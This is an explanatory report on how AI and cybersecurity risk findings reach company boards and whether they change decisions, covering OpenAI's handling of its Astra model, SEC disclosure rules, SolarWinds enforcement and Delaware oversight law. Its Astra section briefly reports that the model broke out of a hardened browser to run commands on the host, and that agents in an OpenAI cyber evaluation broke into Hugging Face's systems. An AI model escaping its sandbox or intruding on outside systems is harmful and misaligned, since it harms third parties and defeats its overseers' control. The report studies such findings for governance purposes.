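# How technical AI risk findings reach boards and whether they change decisions

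## What does it mean for a technical finding to reach a board?

A company's board of directors answers to shareholders for how the company is run. Directors appoint and can remove the chief executive, approve the strategy and budget, limit how much risk the company may take, and oversee management. At a company that depends on complicated technology, much of that oversight concerns questions few directors could answer themselves, such as whether an intruder could get into the payment system or whether a new AI model could help an amateur attack a power grid. Engineers, testers and auditors regularly produce evidence on these questions. A finding is any technical result that bears on risk, such as an evaluation score, an audit exception, an incident, or a report from a red team (people the company asks to attack its own systems).

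Boards have spent about two decades learning to deal with cybersecurity findings, and they are at an early stage of doing the same with AI. The main evidence on whether telling directors about a technical risk reduces it therefore comes from cybersecurity, and includes disclosure rules, court rulings, interviews with directors and breach statistics. The question matters for the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers) and for the far larger number that buy and use AI.

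### What a board decides, and who sits on it

Under the OECD's principles of corporate governance, which many countries use as a template, boards guide strategy, budgets and large investments. They choose, monitor and, if necessary, replace the top executives. They decide which kinds of risk the company will accept and how much of each (its risk appetite), and they make sure that its control and reporting systems work. Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, also requires boards to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and to respond to its warnings.

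Proudfoot, Cram and colleagues (2023) interviewed 35 directors, executives and security experts for *The Importance of Board Member Actions for Cybersecurity Governance and Risk Management*. Like most writers on governance, they say the board's role is to make sure that management does its job properly, not to tell management how to do it. A company's risk posture is the set of risks it actually runs, given its spending, controls, release decisions and limits. This can differ widely from the risk appetite that the board wrote down.

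Executives and directors are mostly different people. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart's annual survey of the S&P 500 (roughly the 500 largest listed US companies) found an average of 10.7 directors per board (Spencer Stuart, 2025). On average, 9.2 were independent, meaning they hold no job at the company and have no close business ties to it. The chief executive was the only insider on 65% of the boards. Technology companies have smaller boards, with about eight directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). With so few insiders on boards, the people who know the technology best are almost never directors. The chief information security officer (CISO), who runs a company's security, attends board meetings as a guest.

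Directors work part-time. The largest groups of independent directors are current or former chief executives (31%) and people from finance (28%). The average board in Spencer Stuart's survey met 7.1 times in the year.

Committees of a few directors do much of the detailed work. Every S&P 500 board has an audit committee, which oversees the accounts, the outside auditor and the company's internal controls. Internal auditors, the employees who check on the rest of the company, can usually report bad news to this committee directly, without going through the executives concerned. Only 11% of these boards have a separate risk committee, mostly at financial firms, where regulators require one. Science and technology committees exist on 18% of boards, but they are most common in healthcare, where they presumably deal with drugs and devices more often than software.

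Most companies have added cybersecurity and AI to the work of an existing committee, usually audit, according to EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) found that nearly half of boards in the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, had assigned AI to a particular committee. A finding about AI will therefore often go to four or five people who meet eight times a year, chaired by someone whose career was in finance.

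### From discovery to follow-up

Most technical findings never reach a board, and they shouldn't. A large company's scanners find thousands of software flaws, and a board that reviewed each one would have no time for other work. An invented but ordinary case shows how one finding might move through a company.

An insurer's security team runs its weekly scan and *discovers* that the server behind the claims system has a known flaw that would let an outsider take control of it. The software's maker has published a patch to fix it, but nobody has installed it. The team then *triages* the flaw, which means working out how much it matters. The server can be reached from the internet, criminals are already using the flaw elsewhere, and the server holds the medical records of two million people.

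*Management review* is harder, because installing the patch means shutting down the claims system for a weekend, and a fifteen-year-old billing program may stop working afterward. The CISO wants to install it now, while the executive in charge of claims wants to wait until the quarter ends. The finding goes higher only if they can't agree, if the remedy costs more than they can approve, or if the exposure exceeds a limit the board has set.

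*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows a division of labour from older industries that is meant to make this stage work. A risk owner, here the head of claims, makes the decision and is accountable for it. A chief risk officer challenges the decision but never makes it. The roles are separate because anyone responsible for meeting the deadline will be tempted to discount the danger.

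Somebody then writes the board paper. It might give the server its own paragraph and set out a choice for the board, or it might count the server among several thousand machines in a patching figure that a dashboard shows in green. Proudfoot and colleagues heard that mostly green dashboards can give directors a false sense of protection. One director, who had also been a chief executive, told them that with most board members, if you "talk about patching they think you are in the garment industry." They also heard that boards discuss cyber in slots too short for proper scrutiny.

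If the discussion goes well, the committee reaches a *decision*. It could insist on the weekend closure. It could also ask why such an old billing program is delaying a security fix, and pay to replace it, which would be more typical of a board. *Follow-up* means that someone scans the server again and tells the committee whether the hole is gone. This is the dullest stage and probably the easiest to skip, but without it no director knows whether anything was done.

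The server inside the green figure reached the board in the sense that it was somewhere in the papers, but no director could have acted on it because nobody told them there was a decision to make. A more useful test is whether the directors learned that they had a choice, what each option would cost, and what might happen if they did nothing. Summaries leave out much of this information as findings are passed up to the board.

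For AI there is a real case to follow, at least for part of the way. Frontier developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, lays out the route from test to decision:

- Automated tests run first, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report.
- An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper testing, for instance by outside experts.
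- The group also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation.
- OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, posted on 7 August 2026, reported that after a few days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra, the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued testing the model.

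OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. The testers worried that it had seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another trial it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It now judged the new safeguards sufficient for a launch, with the most advanced cyber features open at first only to a small group of testers.

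OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "safe enough to release" in 25 days, about half the usual gap between board meetings at an S&P 500 company. A board on the ordinary calendar could have missed the whole episode, and would have had to rely on a committee that can meet at short notice. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI's committee met in that time, since the company didn't mention its board in either post.

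### What counts as a changed decision

A finding has changed a decision if the company does something with its money, products, controls or people that it would not otherwise have done, or if the board takes on a risk in full knowledge of it. The insurer's server and a model near a threshold might lead to changes like these:

| Kind of change | Unpatched claims server | Model near a capability threshold |
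|---|---|---|
| Money moves | The board pays for a new billing system | Computing power goes to monitoring instead of research |
| A release waits or shrinks | The new online claims portal opens late | The model comes out later, or only to vetted users |
| A control becomes compulsory | No internet-facing server may go 14 days without a critical patch | No training run may use tools outside a secure sandbox |
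| An executive answers for it | The head of claims loses a bonus, or the job | The head of research does |
| The board accepts the risk knowingly | The minutes record why the server can wait, until when, and who is watching it | The board approves release with the remaining risk spelled out |

Several of these changes happened at OpenAI that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training, new isolation rules for the company's research systems, and monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Holding executives accountable for a risk may be the rarest kind of change. Proudfoot and colleagues found few formal arrangements for holding chief executives to account, even for cybersecurity.

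Knowing acceptance is hard to recognise because from outside it looks the same as doing nothing. It requires that somebody put the risk and the alternatives in front of the directors, who then chose and left a record of why. Anthropic, another frontier developer, has written a version of this into its rules. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must approve the risk report when the company goes ahead partly on the ground of marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The marginal risk argument is roughly that the company's model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

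Minutes often record only that the committee "received and noted" a report. That proves the directors had the paper, which may matter a great deal if shareholders later sue, but it doesn't change how the company handles the risk. Sometimes that is the right outcome, since a risk within the agreed appetite needs no new decision. A report can also prompt action before the committee meets. The head of claims may patch the server the week before to avoid having to explain the problem, a change the minutes are unlikely to record.

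Observers can also easily credit the board with a change that management made by itself. The Astra delays show that a finding changed what a company did, but not whether telling directors made any difference. Court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, is better evidence on that question. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the OpenAI nonprofit's control over the company, quotes him as saying that the committee twice "formally requested a delay of models" and many other times asked for information or more data. A delay is a changed decision, but a request for data counts only if the answer led to one.

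### Why cybersecurity, and where the comparison breaks

Cyber risk is technical and uncertain, and it involves opponents who adapt, so a good result last year is weak evidence about next year. The same is true of AI, where people look for ways around a model's safeguards and the model itself may take actions that nobody authorised. Few directors have expertise in either field. One director told Proudfoot and colleagues that on a typical board of nine it would be hard to find even one or two members who really understand the finer points of cybersecurity. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 27% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed cyber expertise in 2025, compared with 2.7% for AI. EY's 2026 figure for directors with AI experience is 5%. The definitions surely differ, but both figures suggest that boards have about as much AI expertise now as they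 had cyber expertise some time ago, or less.

The comparison is weakest on who gets hurt. A breach harms customers, but it also hits the company through lost business, repair bills and lawsuits, so a director who asks what it could cost the company will learn about much of the harm. A frontier model could cost its developer little while doing enormous harm to everyone else. Some of that harm can come before there is a product. In 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the harm can fall mainly on others, Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers should disclose risks to society as well as risks to themselves.

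At a frontier developer, the danger also comes from the product itself. The insurer's board can have the server patched and still sell the same insurance. Astra's skill at finding flaws is what alarms people, but it is also a reason defenders want the model. A safeguard that removes the skill removes part of the product, and one that delays the release costs revenue. The executives who bring the finding to the board therefore have far more at stake in its decision than a CISO asking for a weekend's downtime.

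Competitors further complicate a board's decisions about catastrophic AI risk. When a company patches its server, its own risk falls whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rests on the premise that catastrophic AI risk depends on many developers, so the world may end up less safe if a careful one stops while careless ones continue. A board will have trouble telling from its papers alone whether this is an honest account of the company's position or a standing excuse.

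Companies that only use AI are much closer to the cyber case. A bank that buys a model to screen loan applications can switch it off and keep operating, and its directors can ask about it much as they would about any other system. But the people the model wrongly turns down are outside the bank and may never find out why.

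## How did cybersecurity become a board responsibility?

Lawmakers and regulators made cybersecurity a board responsibility in two ways. Some rules require people inside a company to report to the directors. Others require the company to tell investors how its directors oversee cybersecurity risk, but leave the oversight itself to the company. The table lists the main rules in the order they took effect.

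| From | Rule | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | US bank guidelines | Banks | The board approves and oversees the security programme, and gets a report at least yearly |
| 2011 and 2018 | SEC guidance | Listed companies | Nothing new; it explains how older disclosure rules apply to cyber risk |
| 2017 | New York financial rules | Banks, insurers and others licensed by the state | A CISO reports to the board in writing at least yearly |
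| June 2023 | FTC Safeguards Rule, reporting duty | Mortgage lenders, car dealers that arrange loans, and other non-bank finance | The person in charge of security reports to the board in writing at least yearly |
| November 2023 | New York amendments | As in 2017 | The board reviews reports and confirms that security has enough resources |
| December 2023 | SEC Item 106 | Listed companies | The company describes the board's oversight in its annual report |
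| October 2024 | EU NIS2 directive, Article 20 | Larger companies in energy, transport, health and other essential sectors | Management approves and oversees security measures, takes training and can be liable |
| January 2025 | EU DORA regulation | Financial firms | Management bears final responsibility for technology risk and sets a budget for it |

### Rules that require a report to the board

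Four US bank regulators acted first, under a 1999 law that required them to set standards for protecting customer records. They announced their guidelines in a joint release, OCC's *Agencies Adopt Guidelines for Customer Information Security* (2001). The guidelines aimed to prevent "substantial harm or inconvenience to any customer", so they were meant to protect people outside the company from the start.

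Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, a bank's board or one of its committees must approve a written security programme and oversee how management carries it out. The board or committee should also receive a yearly report covering the risk assessment, decisions about controls, outside suppliers, test results, breaches and management's response to them, and any changes management recommends. A director who received all of this would see findings alongside the proposed remedies, which is much more information than a patching metric marked green provides.

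Banks objected to parts of these requirements. According to the regulators' adopting notice, which the FDIC keeps in its archive, some commenters wanted each bank to decide for itself whether its board should approve the security programme. Others wanted the board to approve it once and then delegate. The regulators rejected both proposals because they considered security critical to a bank's safety and soundness. They were more flexible about how closely directors had to supervise the programme. They explained that "oversee" meant a board's conventional supervision, and that day-to-day monitoring was management's job. They considered requiring monthly or quarterly reports but settled on one a year, with extra reports after a material event. They also decided not to make banks appoint a dedicated security officer.

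Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services has required the companies it licenses to appoint a CISO. The original rule, reproduced in Proteus-Cyber's *Section 500.04*, required the CISO to report to the board in writing at least once a year. Under the 2023 amendments, the report must also include plans for fixing any material inadequacies, according to Cullen and Dykman's *New York State Cybersecurity Regulation Expanded to Include New Requirements*. The CISO must also report significant events promptly to the board or to senior officers, according to the text in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*.

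The directors got new duties too. Willkie's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) lists an important one, which is to confirm that management has given security sufficient resources. Directors of the insurer with the unpatched claims server may not be able to judge the flaw, but they would have to ask whether the CISO has enough money, and the CISO might well bring up the fifteen-year-old billing program. The CISO might not answer candidly, however, with the chief executive in the room.

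New York's Department of Financial Services dropped an earlier draft's requirement that boards be actively involved in managing cybersecurity, according to JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again*. The CISO and the company's top executive, rather than its directors, must certify compliance every year. Ropes & Gray's *NYSDFS Expands Requirements for Cybersecurity Governance* (2023) interprets this as part of a growing focus on holding CISOs personally accountable.

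The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices the financial companies that bank regulators don't, copied the list of report contents required of banks almost word for word into its Safeguards Rule, but left out the requirement that the board approve the programme.

European law imposes the most extensive duties. Article 20 of NIS2 requires a company's "management body" to approve and oversee its security measures and to take training. EU countries must ensure that members of that body can be held liable for breaches of the rules. DORA, which covers financial firms, also requires the management body to set the firm's tolerance for technology risk, allocate the budget and arrange to be told about at least the major incidents. But a management body isn't always a board of outsiders. Germany has separate executive and supervisory boards, and its version of NIS2 puts the duty on the executives.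 The law there may make managers more careful without giving the supervisory board any new information.

Rules like these can guarantee that a channel to the board exists. A CISO with a legal duty to report no longer needs an invitation, and a regulator can ask to see the report. But the rules can't ensure that the report is clear or that the board discusses it for long enough. A yearly report is also too slow for most findings. The decision about the insurer's server had to be made within days, and a board that learned of the problem from the annual report would hear too late to act.

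### What listed companies must tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what listed US companies tell their shareholders, but it has no general power to tell them how to secure their computers. In 2011, its staff issued guidance on how existing disclosure rules applied to cyber risks and incidents. The Commission issued its own guidance in 2018, which covered board oversight of risk (Uyeda, 2023, *Statement on the Final Rule*). Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, explained in *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2023) that disclosure had improved but remained inconsistent, and that this inconsistency was the SEC's main reason for writing a new rule.

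The SEC adopted its cybersecurity disclosure rules on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*, 2023). Item 1.05 requires companies to report material incidents promptly. Item 106 requires them to describe their ongoing management of cyber risk in annual reports for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2023.

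eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, the government's online copy of the rule, is short. On the board, a company must:

- describe how the directors oversee risks from cybersecurity threats;
- name the committee responsible, if there is one;
- describe how the board or committee learns about these risks.

The rule goes into more detail on management. The company must describe management's role in assessing and handling material cyber risks. Where applicable, it should say which managers or committees are responsible, what expertise they have, how they track incidents, and whether they report to the board. It must also describe its processes, "if any", for managing material cyber risks, and say whether such risks have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to.

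Because the rule includes the words "if any," a company with no process can comply by saying so. The SEC said when it adopted the rule that it was "indifferent" to whether and how far companies chose to manage a cyber risk. The 2022 proposal would have required companies to say how often the board discussed the subject, but the final rule does not. So the insurer could truthfully write that its audit committee oversees cyber risk and hears from the CISO every quarter. An investor reading that would not learn about the server, or whether the committee had ever changed anything after hearing from the CISO.

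For foreign companies with two boards, Item 106 defines "board" as the supervisory board. The SEC was therefore asking about the people who oversee management, whereas NIS2's duties can fall on management alone.

The most disputed part of the proposal, which would have made companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise, never became law. The idea had been around for years. Lizarraga (2023), one of the commissioners who voted for the final rule, credited a Senate bill first introduced in 2015 with drawing attention to cyber disclosure, and seven senators from both parties wrote in support of disclosing directors' expertise.

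Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Declines to Require Identification of Cybersecurity Expertise on Board* (2023) sets out the objections to requiring companies to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise. Some commenters argued that cyber risk was no different in kind from other risks that directors assess without being specialists. Others feared that companies would feel forced to recruit an expert when too few were available, or that boards would become less diverse. Gerding mentions another concern, that companies would pay for an expert director out of their security budgets.

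The SEC gave three reasons for dropping its proposal that companies disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise. Such expertise might not be material at every company, management does most of the work of designing and running security, and directors with broad experience of risk and strategy often oversee technical subjects well without specialist knowledge. *What's Next for Director Cyber Expertise?* (2023) reports that Gerding also said the proposal was never meant to change who sat on boards. That is hard to reconcile with how disclosure usually works, because a company that has to report having no such director has an obvious reason to appoint one. Caroline Crenshaw, who voted for the rule, wanted the SEC to keep considering the requirement.

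### The case against the rule

The two dissenting commissioners objected to nearly everything that remained. *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers* (Peirce, 2023) focuses largely on cost. One commenter had estimated the cost at up to $523 million at first and $308 million a year afterward. The SEC called this a significant overstatement and estimated outside professional costs at $16 million a year for all companies together, but admitted that it generally couldn't quantify the costs for lack of data. The commenter's estimate was for the longer 2022 proposal, and the SEC's figure excludes staff time, so the true cost probably lies somewhere in the wide range between them.

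Uyeda asked why cybersecurity deserved its own rule when keeping customers or developing products probably matters more to a company's share price. One answer, though the SEC didn't put it quite this way, is that investors can see in the sales figures whether a company keeps its customers, but weak security may not show up in the accounts until someone exploits it.

Peirce's most striking argument was that disclosure would help criminals by showing them which companies to target and how. The US Chamber of Commerce made a related argument in *U.S. Chamber Raises Concern with Impact, Overreach of New SEC Cybersecurity Rule* (2023), saying that companies should report attacks to the government in confidence, as Congress had intended in a 2022 law. In response to such concerns, the SEC replaced a requirement to disclose policies and procedures with a broader description of processes, and let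 companies leave out technical information that would hamper their response to an attack. That seems to solve most of the problem for Item 106, because a hacker gains little from knowing that the audit committee meets the CISO every quarter. Announcing an incident that is still under way carries a more serious risk of helping attackers.

The same cuts strengthened another criticism, because a company that has to reveal less can more easily write something that would fit any company. Gerding said the SEC wanted tailored disclosures, not boilerplate, but its earlier guidance is a discouraging precedent. Peirce quotes a letter from Musaib Ashraf and three other accounting researchers about Ashraf's 2021 study, which found that companies' descriptions of their cyber risks became less distinctive and closer to the SEC's own wording after the SEC's 2011 guidance. The study also found that distinctive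 descriptions were more informative to shareholders.

Boilerplate could still do some good if writing it made companies set up oversight they had lacked. A company preparing its first Item 106 statement has to ask which committee is in charge, and may find that none is. Most large companies, though, already had this oversight. EY's *What Cyber Disclosures Are Telling Shareholders in 2023* (2023) found that before Item 106 applied, 91% of the companies it tracked had told shareholders that a board committee oversaw cybersecurity, up from 72% in 2018. The 2018 guidance, pressure from investors and a run of very public breaches may have contributed to the increase. Any new oversight the rule created was most likely at smaller companies, where Peirce expected the cost to weigh most heavily.

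An investor who reads an Item 106 statement can sell the shares, vote against a director or ask difficult questions. These responses are well founded only if the statement is true, and the SEC was responsible for checking that.

### SolarWinds and the limits of enforcement

In December 2020 SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software for businesses and government agencies, disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. On 30 October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown. In its amended complaint, the SEC alleged "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" (quoted in NYU Law's *Defendant Name*) and accused the defendants of misleading investors about them. Shareholders had separately sued the directors, without success.

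A federal judge threw out most of the SEC's case on 18 July 2024. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website could proceed because the SEC had alleged enough to suggest that Brown knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The judge found the company's other statements before the attack too vague for investors to rely on, and did not consider its first announcements of the attack misleading.

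The court's rejection of two other claims matters more for boards. The SEC had argued that a law requiring internal accounting controls also covered cybersecurity controls. If the court had agreed, the SEC could have punished listed companies for having weak security, not only for misleading people about it. The second claim involved SolarWinds' practice of scoring incidents by severity so that serious ones would go to executives. The SEC said staff had scored two incidents too low, but the judge held that two mistakes did not make the system defective. Companies therefore have some room for honest errors in scoring incidents, though a system that staff seldom follow would be harder to defend.

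The SEC continued to pursue cases about misleading statements. On 22 October 2024 it announced settlements with four technology companies whose systems the same hackers had accessed. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings.

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC said it did |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions |
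| Avaya | $1 million | Mentioned access to a few emails but not to at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Described the intrusion and its risks only in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Left out what code the hackers took and how many encrypted passwords they reached |

Unisys paid more partly because of how it handled findings internally. The SEC said Unisys's policies gave security staff no criteria for deciding which incidents to report outside their department. The people who decided what to tell investors therefore relied on security staff who had no rule for when to inform them. Peirce and Uyeda dissented again and accused the SEC of judging the companies with hindsight.

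None of these five cases tested Item 106, which did not yet exist when the companies made the statements. The SEC penalised no director for poor oversight, and the only individual it pursued was Brown, whose job was to produce and pass on the findings. A CISO who watched the case might reasonably have concluded that writing blunt internal memos was dangerous, which would be a perverse result for a policy meant to inform boards.

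In January 2025, after the presidential election, two of the commissioners who had voted for the rule left, and Peirce and Uyeda became the majority. In February the SEC created a new cyber unit and listed *fraudulent* cyber disclosure among its priorities, which suggests less interest in merely careless statements. On 2 July the parties told the SolarWinds court that they had a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, which means it cannot bring the same claims again.

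The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) mentions the 2024 ruling and the agency's discretion, and adds that the decision to dismiss doesn't necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the stipulation does not address what had changed since July. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing. The law on misleading investors has not changed, but companies now have less reason to expect the SEC to use it over a badly worded account of their security.

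### Where the SEC stands in late 2026

Item 106 itself has so far not changed despite the retreat. The government's online copy for 16 June 2026 still has the 2023 text.

Item 106 has powerful opponents, however. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called for the "minimum effective dose" of disclosure rules, based on financial materiality. Atkins had also asked for comments on the body of rules that contains Item 106. On 10 April five banking and securities trade groups replied that the SEC should repeal both Item 106 and Item 1.05, according to freewritings.law. Failing that, they wanted the SEC to narrow both and protect companies from liability for what they say about future cyber risks. Their main complaint about Item 106 was the one Uyeda made in 2023, that no other risk has its own disclosure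 rule.

The SEC has turned to other rules in the meantime. SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* explains that in June the SEC proposed withdrawing its 2024 climate disclosure rule because it believed the rule exceeded its legal authority. Peirce had made much the same argument against the cyber rule. On 13 November the SEC proposed a large cut to what companies disclose about executive pay, but its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 106 among the provisions it would amend.

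Repeal would affect companies unevenly. Banks would still have to report to their boards every year under the 2001 guidelines, and directors of New York insurers would still have to confirm that cybersecurity had enough money. A listed software company outside finance would go back to the general disclosure rules and the SEC's 2018 guidance. In the United States, whether its directors heard about cyber risk would depend mostly on their duties under state company law and on what management chose to tell them.

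## When can directors be held liable for failing to oversee a technical risk?

Under Delaware law, directors who fail in their duty of oversight may personally owe the company damages, but only if they acted in bad faith. This roughly means that they knew they had to do something and chose not to. Poor judgment, or even serious carelessness, isn't enough. Shareholders of Marriott and SolarWinds sued directors in Delaware after enormous cyberattacks, and both lost before any director had to testify.

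### What shareholders have to show

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments. The case went to the Delaware Court of Chancery, a business court without juries. Its head, William Allen, approved a settlement in 1996 and wrote that directors must make a good-faith attempt to ensure that a reporting system exists. He also called a claim for breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, a line that Will (2021) quoted in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, the Marriott case.

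The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders can make either of two claims:

- **No system.** The directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls.
- **Ignored warnings.** The directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, usually by disregarding red flags (warnings that reached the board).

Both claims require bad faith, largely because of a clause in most companies' charters. Delaware law allows the clause to exempt directors from owing the company damages for carelessness, including gross negligence. The clause can't excuse disloyalty, which under *Stone* includes bad-faith oversight. A shareholder who can show only that the directors did a terrible job therefore has no claim for damages.

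Suppose the insurer's audit committee had read that outsiders could take over the claims server, and still agreed to leave it unpatched until the end of the quarter. That might be a very bad decision, but it would be bad faith only if the directors knew they had a duty to act and deliberately ignored it.

Most suits end at the pleading stage, when a judge looks only at the complaint and the documents it relies on. The claim belongs to the company, which suffered the loss, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must first ask the board to act, unless asking would be futile. To establish futility, the shareholder usually has to show that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or aren't independent of someone who does. Marriott had 14 directors, and the plaintiff, a pension fund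 for St. Louis firefighters, argued that four lacked independence, so it had to show that at least three more faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

It also had to do this with specific facts. Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025) reports that plaintiffs at this stage must rely on company records they have already obtained by request. They have to show what the directors knew before they can question the directors about it.

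### Risks that could sink the company

The Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* made it easier for oversight claims to survive a motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received warnings about food safety, but nobody passed them to the board, which had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The court allowed the suit to continue because food safety was "mission critical" to an ice cream maker.

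Later that year, the Court of Chancery applied similar reasoning to Clovis Oncology, whose prospects depended on one promising drug. It let shareholders sue because they specifically alleged that the board had ignored red flags about the drug. In 2021 the same court let Boeing shareholders proceed with a suit alleging that the board hadn't monitored aircraft safety even after two crashes that killed 346 people.

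These cases led to a surge of new oversight suits. In the SolarWinds case, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Judge Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery noted the surge and wrote that oversight claims remained among the hardest to get past a motion to dismiss.

Those that do get through tend to involve evidence that a company broke the law or tolerated serious misconduct:

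- In 2025 the court let most of the claims proceed against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company, over compliance with drug regulations, as reported by Bonadurer in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.
- Claims against directors of Regions, a bank, also survived. The bank had paid a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to customers, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*.
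- Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a ruling that directors and officers may be liable for failing to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct at work.

Officers have had the same duty since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, though mostly within their own areas of responsibility. A CISO who sees a red flag about security must deal with it or report it upward. In principle, this gives the people who know most about a finding a legal reason to pass it on. Officers, like directors, breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, so a CISO who honestly misjudges a flaw should not be liable.

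Trials of oversight claims are extremely rare. Yehonatan Shiman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025 as perhaps the first such claim involving a public company director to reach trial. The parties settled on the second day. The Blue Bell case went to trial in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about the company's reporting system, or lack of one, had surprised people in court.

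### Marriott: a board that heard about the weaknesses

Marriott bought Starwood, a rival hotel group, in September 2016. Hackers had been inside Starwood's network since July 2014. Marriott's directors had ranked cybersecurity as the company's biggest risk for 2016, but they didn't order a specific check of Starwood's security before the purchase. An internal Marriott report had noted that Starwood's systems lacked some protections for customer data, but the board didn't learn of this until after the deal closed. The table shows what directors heard later, as Will described it from the complaint and Marriott's records.

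| Date | Who heard | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2017 | Audit committee | Internal auditors rated cybersecurity "Needs Improvement"; the plan for responding to incidents was out of date |
| 10 February 2017 | Full board | Starwood hadn't required its hotels to encrypt card data fully or follow the card industry's security standard; management would start fixing the gaps |
| 9 February 2018 | Full board | Marriott was moving Starwood's systems to its own standards, and expected to finish in September 2019 |
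| 3 May 2018 | Audit committee | The outside auditor had assessed the company's technology controls |
| 9 August 2018 | Full board | Four security incidents had involved old Starwood systems |
| 18 September 2018 | Full board | Investigators had found malware on Starwood's system |

On 19 November, Marriott discovered that files the hackers had handled contained customers' personal information. It announced the breach 11 days later and said up to 500 million guests were affected, though it later said the figure was below 383 million.

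Will dismissed the suit in October 2021. The fund brought its claim about the purchase after Delaware's three-year limit had passed. Its claim that Marriott had no reporting system failed because directors had heard about cybersecurity regularly and the company had hired outside experts.

The claim that the directors ignored warnings failed partly because nobody had told them that Marriott was breaking the law. It also failed because falling short of the card industry's standard, which comes from contracts with financial institutions, isn't illegal in itself. British regulators later fined Marriott £18.4 million for breaking data protection law, but the complaint contained no specific facts suggesting that the directors had knowingly allowed the violation.

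The directors also hadn't ignored the problems, because management had reported them with plans to fix them. With hindsight, Will thought the work was "probably too slow," and a year passed before the full board heard about it again. But the directors had no reason to suspect that management wasn't doing what it had promised, and a failed attempt to fix a problem generally isn't bad faith.

The fund also argued that the board should have shut down the reservation system as soon as it heard about the malware. Will replied that nobody alleged the directors had learned that an immediate shutdown was necessary and decided against it. Directors can hardly decide in bad faith if nobody asks them to decide. A vague board paper may therefore give them more legal protection than a precise one, which is a problem for anyone who wants findings to reach boards as clear choices.

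### SolarWinds: a board that heard almost nothing

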